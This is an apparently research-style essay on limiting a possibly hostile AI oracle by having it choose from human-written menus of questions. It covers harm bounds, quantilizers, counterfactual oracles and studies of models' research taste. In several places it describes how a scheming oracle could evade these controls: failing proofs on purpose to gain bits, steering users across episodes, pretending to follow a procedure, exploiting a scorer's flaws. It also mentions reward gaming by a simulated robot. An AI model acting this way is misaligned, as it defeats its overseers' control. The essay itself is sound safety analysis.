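The risk from a menu has a simple upper limit. Suppose people draft *n* questions without any help from the oracle, and each draft has a probability *p* of being harmful to ask. If they pick one at random, the chance of harm is *p*. If a hostile oracle picks, it will choose a harmful question whenever the menu contains one. The chance that at least one of the *n* drafts is harmful is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so letting the oracle choose raises the chance of harm to at most

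*n* · *p*.

With 16 questions and a one-in-a-million chance for each, the limit is 16 in a million, or 1 in 62,500.

The drafts don't have to be independent. If they all came from the same person and shared the same mistakes, they would tend to be harmful together, so the chance that the menu contained a harmful one would be lower than the limit.

The oracle also picks the answer, so the menu contains 128 pairs of questions and answers. Let *p* be the chance that a particular pair is harmful. If *p* is one in a million, the limit on the chance of harm is about 1 in 7,800. Each extra selection bit at most doubles the chance of harm. At about 20 bits, the limit reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything, and a free-text question has far more bits than that.

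An honest oracle can pick the best question from a menu of drafts. If the drafts' usefulness is normally distributed, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A hostile oracle could just as easily pick the least useful draft, and the bandwidth limit does not protect against the wasted effort.

### When nobody knows how risky a question is

The calculation depends on *p*, which people can rarely measure. To be 95% confident that fewer than one question in a million is harmful, they would have to ask roughly three million similar questions and see no harm. They cannot run such a test if the harm they fear is a catastrophe. They would have to rely on their own judgment instead, and one in a million is an extreme degree of confidence to place in it.

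If *p* is 1%, a menu of 16 independent questions has about a 15% chance of containing a harmful one. Reviewers could remove any draft that worried them, or cut the menu to four questions, which would lower the risk to about 4%. If the possible harm were very serious, even the 1% risk of asking one question chosen at random would be unacceptable. A smaller menu also does not help people whose own questions are too dangerous to ask.

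A question may also become more dangerous because the oracle chose it. Suppose one of sixteen questions on a menu asks whether a laboratory's safety plan has a flaw. The laboratory's staff might answer it calmly in a routine review, but panic if a superhuman machine had picked it. An estimate of *p* has to include how people would react to the oracle's choice. The oracle's operators could reduce this effect by mixing its selection with randomly chosen questions and not telling the staff which was which.

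Repeated use also increases the risk. A thousand separate consultations, each with a risk of 16 in a million, have a combined risk of at most 1.6%. But an oracle that planned across episodes could steer people through a series of individually harmless questions that is harmful as a whole.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a similar limit for AI systems that choose actions. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of fairly ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction *q* instead of taking the highest-scoring one. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that the expected cost of picking from the top tenth is at most 10 times that of picking from the whole distribution, and at most 100 times for the top hundredth.

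*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states that a quantilizer takes any particular action at most 1/*q* times as often as the original distribution does. A menu of *n* human-written questions limits an oracle in the same way, with *q* equal to 1/*n*. Quantilizing does slightly better under the same limit, since the top sixteenth of a normal distribution averages 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for the best of 16 draws. This fits Taylor's proof that no other method does better under such a limit.

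The important difference is that quantilizing relies on the machine to follow the procedure, which a hostile machine might only pretend to do. A menu limits the oracle's choice however it behaves, because the oracle can only pick questions that people wrote.

Carey's experiments, which gave simulated agents a faulty score in three tasks, show why the scoring rule still matters. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward for as long as possible, but its score measured how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring human attempts, did better than maximisers in all three tasks. In the hopping task, one quantilizer also clearly beat an agent that imitated all the human attempts, but in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than that agent. Similarly, if people judge questions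 by a poor rule, the question an oracle picks could be worse than one they drew at random.

A contest entry by the user Gurkenglas extends the idea to lists that nobody has written out. People mathematically define a set of permitted outputs and a default distribution over them. The oracle supplies a program that generates outputs at random and proves to a simple checker that no output comes up more than *c* times as often as it would by default. People then run the program once.

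The entry applied this method to answers, but people could also use it for questions. Suppose a template generates a million questions and the default gives each an equal chance. With *c* set to 16, the oracle has to spread its choice over at least 62,500 of them. If a fraction *p* of the million questions are harmful, the chance that the oracle picks a harmful one is at most 16*p*, the same limit as for a menu of 16. People don't have to read the questions, but someone does have to be confident that harmful ones are rare.

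Gurkenglas warns against raising *c* whenever the oracle fails to produce a proof. An oracle that planned across episodes could fail on purpose, gaining one bit each time people doubled *c*. He also notes that random choice may be unsafe for some kinds of output. For example, a program drawn at random from all those that predict a sequence well might be dangerous, even though people who worked hard to write such a program might end up with a safe one.

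The default distribution also has to contain enough useful questions. If it consisted of random strings of letters, almost all of them would be gibberish, and an oracle limited to 16 times the default rate would almost never produce a sensible question. Raising *c* enough to fix this would remove the protection. MIRI makes the same point about quantilizers, whose behaviour depends strongly on the starting distribution. Questions that people have drafted are a much better starting point, because many of them are worth asking.

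### Help from elsewhere

People can also get help with their questions from sources other than the oracle that will answer them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered publishing a list of questions in advance and letting people vote on it. The oracle would then play no part in choosing the questions. Outsiders could suggest questions the operators had missed, and could object if the operators tried to use the oracle for their own benefit.

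The operators would have to trust the voters and whoever decided which questions reached the ballot and in what order, since McKelvey's theorem also applies to people who set agendas. Voting is also slow, which makes it hard to follow up an unexpected answer. Some questions lose their value when they become public. For example, a vote to look for the most serious crime in a particular city would give the criminals time to hide the evidence.

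A weaker AI model, built separately from the oracle, could draft a thousand questions in a few minutes, and people could select 16 for the menu. The same limit on harm would apply, with *p* now describing the model's drafts after people had reviewed them.

Users would then have to trust the weaker model and its builders. As *Reactive Writers* observes, even models that seem neutral have systematic political and moral biases, and any assistant has to choose which framings to offer. These biases would matter more if the same company had built both systems, or had trained one on text written by the other, because the drafts might then favour questions that served a hostile oracle. The weaker model would also have less knowledge than the oracle, and because it learned mostly from human writing, it might miss the same questions that people do, though it would be less likely than they are to miss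 questions that somebody had already written down.

The remaining source is a counterfactual oracle that predicts what people would have asked if they had thought longer. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best ideas for this type of oracle had it report what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai won the $350 prize for such suggestions. In one of his entries, the oracle predicts what a committee would recommend doing next, which can include asking the oracle more questions.

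To get a question this way, people would promise that if an erasure hid the oracle's output, a committee would spend a year deciding what to ask. A program would then compare the committee's question with the oracle's hidden prediction and reward the oracle based on how similar they were. In all other cases, people would read the prediction immediately instead of waiting a year. If erasures happened 1% of the time, a committee would be needed about once in every hundred uses. This scheme also answers the commenter who asked how to reward the oracle for a list that nobody sees.

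The suggestion would be no better than what the committee could have produced. Another commenter made this point about a similar scheme for writing essays, saying that it gives only human-level performance. But a year's thought by a good committee may still be very useful to someone who has only an afternoon to think.

Users would have to trust the program that measures similarity, since an output might exploit a flaw in it to get a high score. They would also have to trust the future that the oracle was predicting. If a hostile AI appeared during the committee's year, it might influence what the committee wrote, and the oracle's prediction would include the result. One commenter raised this problem with Wei Dai's proposal to predict the best future posts on a forum. Wei Dai suggested using a private forum, which would be harder to infiltrate. Another proposed precaution was to stop using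 oracles after an erasure for the length of time the prediction covered, so that a harmful message could not pass back from one oracle to another.

People could combine this design with a menu by writing 16 questions and having the counterfactual oracle predict which one the committee would choose after a year. The program would only have to check whether two numbers matched, which leaves much less room for trickery than measuring the similarity of two texts. Even a hostile oracle could send only 4 bits. But after its year of work, the committee might well find that the right question was not among the 16.

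## Whether asking is the tightest limit

To call question-asking the bottleneck is to claim that better questions would help more than progress on any other obstacle to using the oracle. That claim could be false even if people are bad at asking questions. Even the best question would do little good if the oracle answered it wrongly. People might also lack the money to test the oracle's answers, or refuse to act on an answer that came without reasons.

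### Answers that are often wrong

Proposals for low-bandwidth oracles usually assume a machine far more capable than its users, but researchers can already measure how well existing models do a similar job. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed AI models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one an experienced researcher had preferred. Each choice takes one selection bit. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would match those preferences 77% of the time.

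An unreliable yes or no carries much less than a full bit. If both answers are equally likely and the oracle is right with probability *a*, its answer carries

1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

bits. That comes to about 0.22 bits at 77% and 0.03 bits at 60%. A user would need at least 34 answers of the weaker kind to learn as much as one reliable answer would convey.

The bit count understates how useful the weaker judge is. A funder who picks between two proposals at random gets the better one half the time. An oracle that is right 60% of the time adds 10 percentage points, a fifth of what a perfect oracle would add. But a funder with some judgment may gain nothing. If the funder is 65% sure that proposal A is better and the oracle names B, the funder should still be about 55% sure of A. Neither answer would change the decision, so by Howard's formula the oracle is worthless to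 this funder.

The same accuracy figures show whether a funder would gain more from a longer list or from a better judge. If the proposals' values and the judge's errors both follow a normal distribution, a judge who picks the better of two random proposals with probability *a* makes estimates that have a correlation of

ρ = sin(π(*a* − ½))

with the true values. The expected gain from the judge's favourite among *n* proposals is then *s* · ρ · e(*n*), where *s* is the spread of the proposals and e(*n*) is the expected maximum used earlier.

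| How often the judge picks the better of two | Information per choice | Gain from its favourite of 1,000, in spreads | List from which a perfect judge would gain as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 1.00 | about 4 proposals |
| 77% | 0.22 bits | 2.43 | about 80 proposals |
| 100% | 1 bit | 3.24 | 1,000 proposals |

A funder with the weakest of these judges loses most of the benefit of a long list. Extending the list from a thousand proposals to a million would raise the gain from 1.00 to 1.50 spreads, while raising the judge's accuracy to 77% on the original thousand would raise it to 2.43. For a judge as weak as Fable 5 was on this task, reliability is a tighter limit than list length. Real gains are probably smaller than those in the table, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Random pairs would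 often be closer and harder to judge.

Errors also accumulate when people split a problem into small questions. Finding the page with the first serious error in Masullo's draft takes ten yes-or-no answers. If each answer is right 77% of the time, there is only a 7% chance that all ten are right. Asking again helps if the new errors are independent of the old ones. A majority vote of thirteen independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would be right about 77% of the time, but thirteen copies of one model would mostly make the same mistakes.

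These calculations treat the researchers' preferences as the truth, but nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals from questions that might have motivated 93 human-written proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. If two equally good judges agree 77% of the time and make independent mistakes, each is correct about 87% of the time. An oracle that always picked the better project would match the researchers' preferences only about 87% of the time, and less often if they shared misconceptions.

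The researchers' first impressions were a very poor standard, because before the discussions they agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Some had misread a proposal, and others disagreed about how well a technique would generalise or how much novelty should count. They had 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

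None of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested did measurably better than chance. With 92 pairs, luck alone typically moves a score by about five points, so small differences between models mean little. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its highest reasoning effort and scored 48% at low effort. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in reverse order. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a related weakness in a newer OpenAI model, Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Armstrong and his co-author expected a sufficiently intelligent oracle to infer what its judges wanted, but skill at hard problems does not seem to guarantee that ability.

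### Hypotheses waiting for a test

People can catch a wrong answer by testing it, if they have the time and equipment. But if they think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, a backlog builds up, and more hypotheses would only lengthen it.

A backlog is also a ready-made list of candidates. A scientist with 200 untested hypotheses can easily ask which one to test first, so thinking of candidates is not their most pressing problem.

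Suppose 5% of the 200 hypotheses are true and the laboratory can test ten a year. If it picks them at random, it finds a true one every two years on average. Now suppose an oracle labels each hypothesis true or false and is right 77% of the time. About 15% of the hypotheses it labels true are actually true, so by testing only those, the laboratory finds about 1.5 true ones a year on average. If the oracle were right 99% of the time, the laboratory would find more than eight. Doubling the backlog, with 5% still true, would not raise any of these rates, because the laboratory could still test only ten hypotheses a year.

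Rewarding the oracle uses up tests too. If the laboratory uses half of its tests on randomly chosen rivals, as in the research-funding example, the 77% oracle helps it find 1.0 true hypotheses a year instead of 1.5. That is still twice as many as it would find alone.

Even so, a backlog does not prove that testing is the tightest limit. A laboratory's backlog could be 200 variations on one mistaken idea, and then a new question would help more than a new testing machine.

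Where tests are quick and easy to run, people hardly need an oracle to choose for them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods to make small language models less prone to ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. Testing a method took about 30 minutes of training on a single processor, and the agents wrote up 1,601 methods across all their runs. A funder whose projects take a year each cannot work this way and has much more use for a good first pick, but must also wait a year to find out whether the pick deserved a reward.

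### Acting on a verdict without reasons

A choice given without an explanation is enough when people can follow it up with little effort. An expert directed to one page of a proof can read the page. A foundation told to spend its whole budget on project 618,204 will probably want to know why, particularly if its own staff had ranked the project near the bottom.

The researchers in *TASTE* could resolve such disagreements by talking. When they reported strong confidence after the discussion, their judgments agreed with those of other researchers 68% of the time, compared with between 42% and 59% for every other combination of confidence and stage. People who had misread a proposal or missed earlier work could learn this from a colleague, but they could not learn it from a low-bandwidth oracle.

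Users could recover part of the explanation with a second list. A funder who disagrees with the oracle's pick could ask which of four mistakes best accounts for the disagreement: misreading the proposal, not knowing some earlier work, expecting the technique to generalise badly, or giving too little weight to the problem's importance. From the 2-bit answer, the funder would know where to look. People would still have to think of the possible reasons, so part of the difficulty would remain with the person asking. It is also hard to devise a reward that favours the right reason over one that merely persuades the funder to agree.

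Even people who can measure an answer's success may want an explanation, because a test score shows that a method worked on that test but gives little idea of where else it might work. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper about its method before testing it, so that people could understand the method and perhaps verify or improve it. A separate AI monitor rejected any method whose code did not match the paper.

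*Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts how Krenn and colleagues similarly distinguish prediction from understanding. They say AI could be a "computational microscope", a source of inspiration, or an agent that itself understands. A few-bit answer could fill the first two roles by pointing people to something they had overlooked, but they would have to understand it themselves.

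The effect of distrust is easy to add to the earlier calculation. Suppose people act on a fraction *f* of the oracle's picks and otherwise choose at random. Their expected gain is

*f* · ρ · *s* · e(*n*).

If people ignore half of a perfect oracle's picks, they gain an average of 1.62 standard deviations when it picks from a list of 1,000 options, about as much as they would gain by always following its picks from a list of 12.

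"Bottleneck" is a misleading word for these limits because they multiply, so easing any of them helps, not just the tightest. Doubling the spread of people's ideas doubles the gain, however poor the other factors are, and so does acting on twice as many answers. Adding proposals of the same kind helps least, unless a few ideas are worth far more than the rest.

### AI systems that choose what to study

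If AI systems could choose good problems themselves, human question-asking would matter much less. The study by Chen and colleagues comes close to testing this. They paid 28 researchers, who had each published on at least one of the failures, to spend up to eight hours devising their own methods. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

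The researchers had no chance to see results and revise. The agents' winning score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck inflated it. In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well.

But people had already written the question by choosing the ten failures, inspecting examples from each test by hand and deciding how to combine the scores. These decisions mattered, because when the agents worked to improve their score on only one test of a failure, the improvement did not carry over to other situations. The scoring rule people chose also had a gap. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but the rule allowed them because each drop was small enough to be due to chance.

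Chen and colleagues note that an agent has no target when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) similarly argues that human researchers still have to decide which numbers are worth raising and why. In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025), Krenn, who writes programs that search for new physics experiments, imagines a space of all possible experiments with a fantastic new microscope or gravitational wave detector at some random location. Someone has to define what counts as a fantastic microscope before a program can search that space for one.

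For *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with an important causal question of the model's choosing and a way to answer it. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, without knowing which were which. The graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but preferred the designs of almost all the models released in 2026 to his. They still mostly preferred Snyder's questions to those of the newest models.

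The human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better, which weakens the apparently good evidence that choosing questions remains human work. Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality in political science is a meaningful target at all, or whether people value some questions partly because a person asked them. If experts cannot agree on what makes a question good, they will also struggle to reward an oracle for choosing one.

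*IdeaTaste* (2026) locates the weakness elsewhere. It compares more than 90,000 proposals that six models wrote from the literature available in 2025 with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Matching what people did is an odd test of judgment, since a model that chose a better problem than everyone else would score badly. However, experts who did not know which work was human also rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chances of success. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

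The two results can be reconciled. A model can learn which tasks a field considers important by reading its papers, and it can learn from Snyder's work what a convincing design looks like. Neither ability shows that it can find an important problem the field has missed. Hall and Myers mention an October 2026 analysis, published by P-Zero, that put AI's "experimental research taste" above a human expert baseline. But it covered AI research and development, which they consider a much cleaner field than the study of politics.

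Models may well get better at this, as they did at research design within a couple of years. AI systems in general would then rely less on people to ask the questions, and this includes agents that pick a problem, work on it and report back. An oracle restricted to a short list would not benefit directly from this ability, because its design doesn't allow it to propose anything.

The oracle's users could have other models draft the list, but those drafts may be less varied than they look. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy belonged to the family that dominated the published literature. When they rejected any method that a model rated insufficiently novel, the agents' winning idea for sycophancy scored well above the researchers' ideas on novelty but did worse in a separate audit. The same requirement led to a much better method for reducing power seeking.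 The oracle could help people choose between such drafts, but if it could identify a better question than any of them, it could at most pick "none of the above", and only if that option was on the list.
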